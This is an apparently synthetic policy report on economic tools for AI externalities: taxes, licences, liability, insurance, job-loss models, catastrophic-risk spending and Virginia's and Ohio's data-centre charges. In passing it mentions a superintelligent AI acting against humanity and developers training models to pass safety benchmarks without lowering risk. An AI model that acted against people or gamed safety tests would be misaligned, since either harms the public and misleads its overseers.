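# Regulating the externalities of artificial general intelligence: what regulators can and cannot solve

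## What an externality is and how regulators correct one

A negative externality is a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. A data centre run by a company building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can push up electricity bills for nearby households. A model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers can hurt patients who have never dealt with the company that trained it. In both cases, the company keeps its revenue. Economists have studied externalities for about a century, mostly those from factories and farms, and governments' remedies include taxes, licences, lawsuits and compulsory insurance. This report covers what regulators can and cannot do with these remedies when a company can profit from a model that endangers strangers.

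Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). Researchers use different thresholds for AGI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) compare a system with a well-educated adult and give ten abilities equal weight, so a system that cannot store long-term memories loses a tenth of the score, however good it is at mathematics. Burnell and colleagues would rank a system against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education.

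In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, both said that AGI was here, but neither gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Two months later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees. The professor Ethan Mollick called one of the six, Claude Fable 5.2, "jagged AGI", according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is a fair label for systems that far outdo people at some tasks and fail at others. A regulator can act without settling whether AGI has arrived, because a model well short of AGI can still hurt people who never agreed to the risk.

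### A factory and its neighbours

The standard example of an externality is factory smoke. In *The Economics of Welfare*, the economist Arthur Pigou wrote that smoke in large towns inflicts "a heavy uncharged loss on the community" through damage to buildings and vegetables, extra washing and extra lighting. His general description still holds. One person provides a paid service to another and also harms or benefits third parties, who cannot practically collect compensation for the harm and owe nothing for the benefit.

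Suppose a factory sells its goods in batches at $100 each and produces too little to affect that price. The private cost of a batch is what the owner pays to make it, and it rises as the factory produces more. Soot from each batch also does $25 of harm to the neighbours. The social cost is the private cost plus that $25.

| Batch in the week | Private cost | Smoke damage | Social cost | Owner's total profit | Total profit minus total damage |
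|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $25 | $65 | $60 | $35 |
| 2 | $50 | $25 | $75 | $110 | $60 |
| 3 | $60 | $25 | $85 | $150 | $75 |
| 4 | $70 | $25 | $95 | $180 | $80 |
| 5 | $80 | $25 | $105 | $200 | $75 |
| 6 | $90 | $25 | $115 | $210 | $60 |

An owner who pays nothing for the smoke makes six batches, because each sells for more than it costs to make. The last two add $30 of profit but $50 of smoke damage, so they leave the owner and neighbours worse off overall. The social optimum, the outcome that maximizes total benefits minus total costs, whoever bears them, is four batches. That output still causes $100 of smoke damage a week, but banning the factory to prevent it would also eliminate $180 of profit.

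Some losses to outsiders should not be counted with the smoke damage. If a rival opens with better machines and the market price drops by $10 a batch, the owner loses $10 on each batch, but buyers gain the same $10. Pigou called it a fallacy to count such losses as a social cost, and he criticised towns that put off electric lighting to protect their own gas works. A firm's loss of customers to a cheaper AI service is the same kind of loss.

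A positive externality is a benefit to people outside the transaction, such as the light that a lamp at a private door throws on the street. Pigou thought scientific research was the most important case, because much of its value goes to the public and little to the inventor. The matching remedy for positive externalities is a subsidy. An internality is a harm that users do to themselves because they misjudge a product's effect on them, as when someone underestimates how hard it will be to stop using a companion chatbot. Charging a company for harm to strangers does not address internalities, because the person harmed is the customer.

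### Taxes and limits

A Pigouvian tax is a tax equal to the cost that an activity imposes on others. With a tax of $25 a batch, the fifth batch costs the owner $105 and sells for $100, so the owner stops at four. The regulator does not have to know anything about the factory's wages or machines to get this result. The size of the damage is enough. (Where damage per batch varies with output, the right tax is the damage done by the last batch at the optimum.)

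The effect of a tax depends heavily on what exactly the government taxes. Suppose a filter costs $30 a week and cuts the damage from $25 to $12 a batch. If the tax depends on how much smoke the owner emits, the owner fits the filter, makes five batches and clears $110 after tax, compared with $80 without it. That is also the new social optimum. If the tax is a flat $25 a batch regardless of smoke, the filter saves the owner nothing, so the owner doesn't buy it. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, raise the same concern about taxes on AI, many of which would have to fall on a measurable proxy for the harm, such as electricity use.

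They also list complaints about corrective taxes in general. Firms can treat the tax as a fee and carry on, which is true, and for the first four batches is the intended result. The money does not reach the people harmed unless legislators earmark it for them. Firms may also pass the tax on to their customers, though higher prices are often how the tax reduces the harmful activity.

A regulator can instead set the quantity directly, by licensing the factory for four batches a week. In theory, the outcome is the same as under the tax, except that the owner keeps the $100 that would have gone to the treasury. But to choose that limit, the regulator must know the owner's costs as well as the neighbours' losses, and owners have an incentive to misreport their costs. A licence can also carry conditions, such as an inspection before the furnace is lit. Although Pigou is associated with taxes, he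 wanted direct control where many people's activities interact in complicated ways. His example was town planning, where he thought some authority had to limit the height and density of buildings.

### Liability and insurance

Taxes and licences apply before the harm (ex-ante) and are based on its expected size, while liability applies afterwards (ex-post) and is based on its actual size. Under strict liability, the owner must pay for any harm caused, even if they were not careless. If the neighbours can always sue and always win, strict liability has the same effect as the tax, except that the owner pays the $25 a batch to the neighbours.

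Negligence is a narrower rule, under which the owner is liable only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. If a court decides that reasonable care means fitting the filter, the owner fits it, owes nothing for the soot that still gets through, and makes six batches. The sixth earns $10 and does $12 of damage. Negligence therefore leads the owner to install the filter but still run the factory a little too much, because the owner doesn't pay for the harm that remains. The gap is only $2 here, but it grows with the danger that remains after every reasonable precaution.

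Lawsuits also cost money. If fifty households share $150 of weekly damage, each loses $3 a week, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Mapping AI Policy* that developers bear the initial costs of complying with preventive AI rules, whereas under liability the victims bear the loss first and then have to pursue compensation through a slow and uncertain process. They expect a system that relies heavily on lawsuits to undercompensate groups whose individual losses are small, even if the total is large.

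Compulsory insurance is for rarer and bigger accidents. Suppose the boiler has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of exploding and doing $5 million of damage next door, an expected loss of $5,000 a year. An owner who has too little money to pay the full damages is called judgment-proof, and isn't deterred by the part they can't pay. If the owner must insure for the whole $5 million, an insurer will want at least $5,000 a year. A safety valve that costs $2,000 a year and halves the risk should take about $2,500 off the premium, so the owner has a reason to buy one. This assumes the insurer can tell a safe boiler from a dangerous one. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the approach to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and favours strict but limited developer liability for a narrow class of catastrophic accidents.

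### Bargaining

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Ronald Coase (1960) objected to the reasoning that smoke should be taxed because it harms the neighbours. He argued that harm is reciprocal, since protecting the neighbours hurts the factory owner, and that the task is to avoid the greater harm. If the parties can bargain at no cost, they will find the better outcome themselves.

Without the filter, the factory's fifth and sixth batches together earn the owner $30 and cost the neighbours $50, so both sides gain if the neighbours pay the owner an amount between those figures to stop at four. If the neighbours instead have a legal right to clean air, the owner buys permission for four batches, each of which earns at least $30 and does $25 of damage, but not for a fifth. The law determines who pays whom, but the amount of smoke is the same in both cases. In Coase's own example, a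 cattle-raiser's third steer tramples $3 worth of a farmer's crops. Keeping the steer costs the cattle-raiser $3 whether he has to compensate the farmer for the damage or turns down $3 from the farmer to get rid of the animal.

Bargaining can even lead to solutions that a damages rule alone would not. In another of Coase's cases, a farmer makes a profit of $2 from a field where cattle do $3 of damage. If the cattle-raiser has to compensate the farmer in full, the farmer keeps planting. But both would gain if the cattle-raiser paid the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the field empty.

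Bargaining is costly, however, because people have to find one another, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Stopping the factory at four batches is worth $20 a week to the two sides together, so they will not reach a deal if organising the fifty households costs more than that. Each household would also rather let the other forty-nine pay. Private bargaining is not a serious option when millions of people each face a small risk from a model whose developer they may not be able to name.

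Coase accepted this, and thought government regulation was most likely to help in cases like smoke, where many people are involved. He also insisted that regulation has its own costs. If the town spends $25 a week on inspectors to capture a $20 gain, it ends up poorer. He added that officials are fallible and under political pressure, and that doing nothing is always an option.

### What the tools need in order to work

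The factory is an easy case. Everyone can see the chimney, the damage is the same every time, the owner lives in town and has money, and the soot washes off. The tools depend on those facts, which amount to four conditions:

- Someone can measure the harm.
- Someone can identify the injurer, and the injurer can pay.
- The authorities can enforce the rule wherever the activity can go.
- People can reverse their mistakes.

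The following chapters examine whether advanced AI meets these conditions. Regulatory tools depend on the conditions to different degrees, and a licence, for example, does not require the owner to be rich.

A tax can fail if the regulator estimates the damage too low or too high. If the regulator puts the damage from the factory with no filter at $8 a batch, the owner pays the tax and makes all six batches. If the regulator puts it at $45, the owner makes only two, and the town's total gain is $60, the same as with no tax. The regulator can at least check an estimate of soot damage against laundry bills. The possible harms from AI range from higher electricity prices to a small chance of mass death, and there is no bill to check for the second. Even the effect on electricity is hard to measure. Utilities meter a data centre's electricity, but Faivre and Cen point out that separating the AI-related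 share from the rest is much harder.

Identifying who caused the harm matters most for liability. If the neighbours can prove where the smoke came from only half of the time, the owner expects to pay $12.50 a batch and makes a fifth batch. Curl and Rozenshtein note that courts need a defendant they can name, reach and compel to pay, and that AI harms may come from foreign governments, anonymous users or autonomous systems, or have no single source. Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, would often put the burden on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. If a user follows a chatbot's false medical advice, that party could be the developer, the company that deployed the model, the platform that spread the answer or the user, and reasonable people will disagree about which.

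Regulation can also cause leakage, in which a regulated activity moves to a place where the rule does not apply. A factory owner who faces a smoke tax in one county can rebuild in the next, though the old neighbours usually still get cleaner air. But a company that trains its model abroad can still sell it everywhere, and losing control of it could cause harm everywhere, so the original country may lose the tax revenue and still face the danger.

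Regulators can rely more on trial and error when a harm is reversible. If a town taxes smoke at $8 and the washing still gets dirty, it can raise the rate next year. Curl and Rozenshtein conclude that prevention is more valuable where people cannot undo the harm, or where it spreads too fast for anyone to respond. They give election interference as an example, since voters cannot take back their votes. But prevention requires forecasting the harm, which is hard for a technology with as many uses as AI, and a rule based on a bad forecast can block a lot of harmless activity.

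## Which harms from advanced AI fall on outsiders, and how large they are

Before choosing a tool, a regulator needs to know whether a harm falls on people outside the transaction and roughly how big it is. Faivre and Cen list eight harms from AI that a tax might address. For each they explain why it may be an externality and why it is hard to measure. They use a fairly loose definition of an externality. Under a stricter one, which leaves out losses that only reflect a change in prices, the main harms on their list look like this:

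| Alleged harm | Who bears it | Is it an externality? | Why it is hard to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher electricity and water bills | Households near data centres | Partly | AI is only one of a data centre's uses |
| Lost jobs | Displaced workers, taxpayers | Usually not, with exceptions | Displacement looks much like ordinary productivity growth |
| Misinformation | Readers, platforms, public bodies | Yes, unless the person misled is the user | Damage is hard to trace to one output |
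| Bias and loss of privacy | Job applicants, borrowers, people whose data trained the model | Mostly | Privacy and fair treatment have no market price |
| Cyberattacks | Victims, and everyone who has to spend more on security | Yes | Nobody knows in advance which abilities criminals will use |
| Catastrophe | Potentially everyone | Yes | It has never happened |

Utilities build power lines and plants for the demand they expect from data centres. If that demand falls short, Faivre and Cen explain, regulators may let the utilities recover the money from other customers, whose own use has not changed. This shifted cost is an externality, and a utility commission can deal with it through the tariffs it sets for data centres. A rise in the market price of power caused by data centres is not a social cost in itself, because generating companies gain what households lose. The utility AEP Ohio told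 residential customers to expect a $27 rise in their bills in June 2025, partly because of data centres, but that figure mixes market prices with shifted costs. Local water shortages also harm outsiders.

Misinformation can hurt both users and outsiders. A lawyer who files a brief full of cases invented by an AI hurts himself, which is an internality, and wastes the time of the judge and the other side, which is an externality. Cyberattacks are a clearer case of an externality. The victims lose money directly, and organisations that criminals never attack still have to pay more for defences and insurance.

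### Lost jobs

Suppose an insurer pays a claims clerk $60,000 a year and replaces the clerk with an AI system that costs $20,000 to run. The clerk finds another job at $45,000. The insurer gains $40,000 and the clerk loses $15,000, so together they are $25,000 better off. The claims still get processed, and the clerk now produces something else. The clerk's loss is real, but it is the same kind the factory owner suffered when a rival opened with better machines. Faivre and Cen agree that replacing labour "is not itself an externality". A government may still want to compensate the clerk out of fairness.

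This conclusion depends on the clerk finding other work. If the clerk never works again and gets no value from the free time, the clerk loses $60,000 and the insurer still gains only $40,000. Taxpayers also lose, because the clerk pays less in income and payroll taxes and may claim benefits, while the insurer owes no payroll tax on the AI system. The insurer has no reason to consider that loss, so it is an externality.

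*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that layoffs also harm other firms. People who lose their jobs spend less, and most of the spending they cut would have gone to firms other than the one that laid them off.

In their model, several identical firms sell to the same customers, and each firm decides what fraction of its tasks to automate. For example, with seven firms, a wage of $100 a task and an AI cost of $30, automating a task saves $70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits, so they are left $70 short. They would have spent half of that, $35, on these firms' products. The seven firms share the lost sales equally, so the firm that automates the task loses $5 and its six rivals lose $30 between them.

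Automation gets harder as a firm moves from easy tasks to difficult ones. Suppose the cost of fitting AI to the next task rises by $1 for each percentage point of tasks that the firm has already automated. Each firm then keeps going until that cost reaches $65, which is the $70 saving minus its own $5 of lost sales, and so it automates 65% of its tasks. If the seven firms could decide together, they would count the full $35 and stop at 35%. In general the gap is

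ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k

where ℓ is the lost spending per automated task, N is the number of firms and k is how fast the cost of fitting AI rises.

The firms also earn less this way. With these numbers, automation raises each firm's profit by about $1.60 per task at 65% automation, compared with about $6.10 at 35%. Each firm still chooses 65% because that is its best choice whatever the others do. A monopolist would stop at 35%, so more competition makes the problem worse.

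A tax of $30 on each automated task would bring the firms back to 35%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that neither a universal basic income nor a tax on profits would change how much firms automate, since neither affects whether automating the next task is profitable. Retraining helps, because workers who find good jobs keep spending. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs than the ones they lost, the externality would become positive and firms would automate too slowly.

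I think the model's weak point is its treatment of prices. In the basic version, each firm's output is fixed, so when demand falls, the price falls and customers get the same goods for less money. Buyers gain some of what the firms lose, which makes the firms' loss look like another price effect. The model measures welfare in wages and profits, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that this understates how much people can buy when AI also raises output. Weak demand does more serious damage if it leaves people who want to work without jobs.

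Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model an economy where wages adjust slowly, so automation can cause a slump with high unemployment, again because each firm ignores the sales that other firms lose when it lays off workers. If the central bank keeps the economy at full employment, the model produces a boom instead. But the bank may have to accept higher inflation at first, and later it may be unable to cut interest rates far enough. They therefore suggest adding employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes. On this account, the harm from lost demand depends heavily on how well central banks and treasuries respond, and a tax on automation is one of several remedies. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas themselves describe a "structural vulnerability" and say that layoffs have not yet reached the scale at which the effect would show up in profits.

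Forecasts of the job losses vary widely. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and forecasters with strong track records what would happen if AI surpassed humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the experts expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the drop, or some 10 million jobs. They disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive, so better tests of AI models would settle only the smaller part of the dispute.

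### A small chance of an enormous loss

American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules. They infer this figure from how people trade money against small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

Suppose a company is about to release a model that has a 0.1% chance of killing 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States. The expected number of deaths is 340,000, and the expected cost is $3.4 trillion, or $10,000 for each person at risk. If the company is worth $1 trillion and can lose only its own value, its expected loss is $1 billion, or 1/3,400 of the expected cost.

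The gap changes which risks look acceptable. Suppose the release would bring in $50 billion of profit and have no other benefits. The company would expect to gain at any risk of catastrophe below 5%. If everyone's lives are counted, the release would be worthwhile only at a risk below about 1 in 68,000. Insurers might narrow the gap, but they have no past claims to help them price such a loss.

The developers would die too, which gives them a reason for care, but a small one relative to the total expected cost. If the dead included 20,000 employees and relatives, their lives would add $200 million to the expected cost that the company counts, bringing it to $1.2 billion out of $3.4 trillion. An executive who values his own life at $1 billion, a hundred times the official figure, should be willing to pay up to $1 million to avoid a 0.1% risk of death, and a successful release could earn him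 far more.

Developers also disagree about the danger. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, point out that the developers who most underestimate the risk are the most likely to release a dangerous model. Fear of death does not deter a developer who thinks the model is safe, and it deters others less if they expect a rival to release an equally dangerous one.

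### How much society should spend

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treats the problem as a choice between consumption now and a better chance of surviving. A representative person has income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. The probability of extinction, δ(x), falls as spending rises. The best level of spending satisfies the first-order condition

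u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the value of the last dollar of consumption that the person gives up. The right side is the reduction in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by V, the value of future life, which β discounts because it comes later. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the same condition becomes

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious figure and puts the risk at 1%. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 times annual US consumption per person ($56,000). The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so even with cautious inputs it could be worth spending close to 1.8% of GDP.

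That sum treats the effectiveness of spending as fixed, although the first billion dollars probably achieves more than the hundredth. In the full model, the risk is a one-off 1% chance of extinction ten years from now, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

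| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in 33.1% of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

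With a risk of 0.1% and everything else at the baseline, the best amount to spend is zero, because by Jones's approximation the first dollar would return about 30 cents' worth of reduced risk. This is true even though a 0.1% risk to 340 million people has an expected cost of $3.4 trillion. A cheaper precaution, such as delaying one dangerous release, could still be well worth its cost.

Only some of the model's inputs come from data. Consumption per person comes from national accounts. The value of a life is estimated from surveys and from the extra pay that people demand for dangerous jobs, though Shulman and Thornley note that the US Department of Transportation's range for 2021 ran from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Those studies typically involve risks of around 1 in 10,000, so applying their results to a 1% risk is questionable. The discount rate and the rate at which extra consumption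 loses value are conventional choices. The size of the risk, its timing, the share of it that money can remove and the effectiveness of spending are guesses. Running the model 10 million times shows how the answer varies across those guesses, but it doesn't make them more reliable.

Estimates of the existential risk from AI vary widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. According to the paper, AI researchers have no known special skill at forecasting, and the wording of questions substantially changed their answers. In a separate forecasting tournament, AI experts gave an average estimate of 3% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours'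 *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*.

Those two estimates come to about 0.4% and 0.05% a decade if the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100. With Jones's other baseline assumptions, the first would justify spending more than 5% of GDP a year, while the second would justify no spending. If most of the risk falls in the next ten years, even the lower estimate might justify some spending.

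Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion to Jones using ordinary cost-benefit analysis, also without counting future generations. They consider a $400 billion package against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and assume that it would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after heavy discounting for the delay. The 0.1-point reduction is a judgement, which they defend as modest. Most of the package goes to preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance, so the result is only weak evidence about spending on AI.

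### From a budget to a rule

Even with a precise figure for the best level of safety spending, a legislature would not know what to enact. Jones's model has one representative person, who pays for safety and receives all the benefit. It includes no AI company, rival or regulator, so it cannot show how any of them would respond to a tax or a licence. It also takes the development of AI as given, which leaves out the option of slowing it down.

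A government that accepted the figure of 1.8% of GDP, about $500 billion a year in the United States, could fund research, pay for inspectors or require companies to run their own tests. It could also count the output lost by delaying risky models as part of the spending. These measures could cost the same and reduce the risk by very different amounts, and money spent on paperwork might not reduce it at all. To choose among them, a regulator needs to know how much each measure reduces the risk from a particular activity, but the model includes only an assumed effect for spending as a whole. Jones leaves the choice open, and ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue for safety research.

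### Benefits to outsiders

Advanced AI could also have very large positive externalities, especially if it speeds up medical research. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked how large a one-time risk of extinction society should accept in exchange for such benefits. The AI in his model raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, so it is far more capable than today's.

How much risk society should accept from advanced AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If doubling people's consumption halves the value of another dollar to them, society should accept a risk of up to about one in three. If it cuts that value to a quarter, the limit is 4.9%, and even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because rich people gain little from more goods.

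If AI also lengthens lives by halving the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the acceptable risk in the second case rises from 4.9% to 29%. This is because extra goods lose their value to people much faster than extra years of life do, and a death from cancer counts the same in the model as a death from AI.

This is a serious argument against delay. Among 340 million people, halving the death rate would save 1.7 million lives a year, while removing a 0.1% chance that all of them die would save 340,000 lives on average. If one release would halve the death rate at once, delaying it by more than about ten weeks to remove that risk would lose more lives than it saved.

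But few releases could do anything like that. A model that mostly writes code and advertisements will save few lives, and the promise of later cures is a poor reason to accept its risks. The ten-week figure also counts all deaths equally, although most people who die in an ordinary year are old and a catastrophe would kill many children. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best if the risk can fall in the meantime, and that many people regard a 10% chance of extinction as worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. His limits also describe the risk that society as a whole might accept, so they don't entitle one company to take that risk on everyone's behalf.

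### Whether AGI is a myth

A more basic objection, stated in the title of the 2025 article *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance*, is that AGI is a myth and that policies built around it address the wrong problems. The sceptics have a point about definitions, since a law that applied only to "AGI" would invite argument over which models qualified.

The $3.4 trillion estimate, however, depends on the chance of a catastrophe and the number of people it would kill, not on whether the model matches humans at most tasks. Jones describes two dangers: people using AI to do something terrible, such as designing a virus, and a superintelligent AI acting against humanity. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible can dismiss the second but still has to estimate the first, since a model could be very good at virology and poor at most other things. Doubting that AGI is possible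 also weakens the case for accepting risk, because 10% growth and a halved death rate probably require something close to AGI.

The claim about distraction is harder to judge. Legislators have limited time, and harms such as shifted electricity costs are easier to measure and fix than a small chance of extinction. But legislators can work on both. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, and the lawmakers did so during a loud public argument about whether AI could kill everyone.

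## Taxing harm compared with testing and approving models

Virginia's electricity tax and a related charge in Ohio apply to harm that a regulator can measure fairly easily. A meter records the electricity, the affected households share a grid with the data centre, and the utility already bills the company. Even in these cases, how much good the charge does depends on its details.

### Charging data centres for power

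Fifty prospective data-centre customers once asked AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, for a total of 30 gigawatts (GW), roughly three times New York City's peak demand, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. The utility paused new connections, and the state's utility regulator, PUCO (2025), later ordered a new tariff so that other customers would not pay for underused lines.

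The utility AEP Ohio now requires new, large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the electricity capacity they contract for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years (Ohio Consumers' Counsel, *Data Centers in Ohio*, 2026). For parts of its bill, a site that contracts for 100 megawatts and uses 40 pays as if it had used 85, up from 60 under the earlier 60% minimum. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* also sets a fee of up to $100,000 for the engineering study that a new site needs.

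The tariff has a similar effect to a tax, although the money goes to the utility. It puts a price on reserved capacity, which causes the shifted costs. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on electricity use encourages companies to use less, while a tax on reserved capacity encourages them to make their demand more predictable. Companies responded to the tariff, and the capacity under study fell from 30 GW to 13 GW. Developers signed agreements for only 5.6 GW. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association says the 30 GW figure was already speculative, WOWO reported. If so, the fall overstates what the tariff achieved.

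The Ohio Manufacturers' Association (2026) objects mainly to the tariff's effect on demand forecasts. In the forecasts it gives PJM, the regional grid operator, AEP Ohio multiplies the capacity that data centres request by the tariff's minimum percentage. The association argues that raising the minimum from 60% to 85% therefore raised the forecast by more than 40% per data centre. On 13 GW of requests, that adds about 3.3 GW. PJM's independent market monitor found that forecasts for unbuilt data centres had raised the region's capacity costs by $21.3 billion over three years. Part of that sum is a transfer from customers to power companies, but building a plant for demand that never arrives is a real waste. AEP Ohio told Utility Dive that it was changing its forecasts to count only signed contracts, which should remove much of the problem.

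The manufacturers have a stake in this dispute. Their energy group signed a rival settlement with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the Ohio Consumers' Counsel says the companies' proposal would have shifted more costs onto households. But the Ohio Manufacturers' Association is right to argue in *‘Hopefully’ Is Not Customer Protection* that a tariff in one state can't stop bad forecasts from raising prices across the whole regional market.

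The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges data centre operators 1.1 cents for each kilowatt-hour they use from July 2026 to July 2028. A site that draws 100 megawatts around the clock owes about $9.6 million a year. The tax covers power generated on site, so an operator can't avoid it by installing gas turbines. It applies to data centres in general, so nobody has to work out how much of the electricity went to AI.

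The tax is odd as a corrective tax because the state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest to operators in proportion to what they paid. The industry reaches that cap at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Beyond that, operators as a group pay no additional tax for using more electricity, and at 80 billion kilowatt-hours the effective rate falls to 0.75 cents per kilowatt-hour. The rate is also the same at three in the morning as on the hottest afternoon of the year, when the grid is under far more strain.

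The tax came out of a budget compromise in which legislators kept a sales-tax exemption for data centres. The exemption costs the state more than $1.5 billion a year, according to Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax*, so Virginia still forgoes at least $900 million a year more than the new tax can raise. The revenue helps lower health insurance rates for 200,000 people, and Yancey (2026) warns in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates* that the state may now have a stake in seeing more data centres built. The cap on the tax limits that incentive, because growth beyond it brings in no more money.

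### What a tax on catastrophe would be levied on

For the risk of catastrophe, no meter exists. A government would have to tax something it can measure and hope that the danger rises and falls with it. Faivre and Cen discuss several candidates, and all of them track the danger poorly:

| What the government taxes | Why it is a poor guide to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|
| Computing power (compute) | A safe model and a dangerous one can use the same amount |
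| Tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes | A dangerous answer can be as short as a harmless one |
| Electricity | It has the faults of compute, and data centres also use it for everything else |
| Revenue or profit | A dangerous model can earn very little |

Compute is the most natural thing to tax, because training a very capable model takes a lot of it. But a developer can reduce its tax by training more efficiently, even though the model is just as capable and dangerous. Safety tests use compute too, so the tax would make them more expensive. Faivre and Cen note that if the government taxes only purchases of compute, large companies can avoid the tax by building their own data centres. A tax that applied only above a certain model size would encourage companies to keep their models just below that size.

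A tax on tokens applies to the use of a model and misses most of its development. The previous chapter's example was a release with a 0.1% chance of killing 340 million people, at an expected cost of $3.4 trillion. If the model went on to process a quadrillion tokens, the tax would have to be $3,400 per million tokens to cover that cost. Few people would pay that, so the tax would amount to a ban. A student getting help with an essay would also pay the same rate as someone designing a virus, and a thief who copied the model would pay no tax.

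Taxes on revenue or profit would fall on the companies that gain most from frontier AI. However, a company with $50 billion of revenue and a 10% revenue tax owes $5 billion whether its model has a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. The tax gives the company no reason to make the model safer, just as a flat tax on each batch gives a factory owner no reason to buy a filter. Faivre and Cen suggest lower taxes for models that do well on safety benchmarks, but they warn that developers may learn to pass the tests without reducing the risk.

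A poorly targeted tax can still raise money for oversight. Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the 2026 fiscal year, with up to $10 million for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Virginia's tax could raise more than ten times that $55 million every year. A tax to fund oversight needs only to raise reliable revenue without doing much damage, so its rate doesn't have to match any estimate of harm.

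### A tax on the harm itself

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes that the government can observe the harm a model does to outsiders and charge the developer exactly that amount. It finds that taxes can still fail, because developers and regulators disagree about the risk.

In the model, a single developer has built an AI system and can sell it to N identical households over two periods, the short run and the long run. In the short run, the developer decides how many households may use the system. In the long run, after seeing what happened, it either releases the system to everyone or withdraws it. Each additional user increases the harm to all households, including those that don't use the system. One example is AI-driven social media that polarises public opinion.

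Let b be the system's value to a user, minus any harm the user expects to suffer personally from it. The developer is a monopolist and charges each user b. Let h be the expected harm that one more user does to each household. Let χ (chi) be the developer's own exposure to that harm, where 0 means the harm does not affect the developer and 1 means the developer suffers as much as one household does.

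Without regulation, and leaving aside what it might learn from a test, the developer releases the system if

b ≥ χ × h (by the developer's estimate)

A planner who cares about everyone would release it only if

b ≥ (N + χ) × h (by society's estimate)

These rules differ because the planner counts the harm to all N households, while the developer counts only its own share. The planner and developer may also disagree about h. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are never more worried than society, and often less.

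Suppose there are 1 million households, the system is worth $100 to each user, and each user causes an expected $0.001 of harm to every household. The total expected harm is $1,000 per user, so society loses an average of $900 for each user. A developer that is as exposed as one household expects to lose $0.001 per user and earns $100, so it releases the system. If every household uses it, each pays $100 for something worth $100 and suffers an expected $1,000 of harm. The planner would withhold the system if each user's expected harm to each household were above $0.0001, while the developer would tolerate up to $100.

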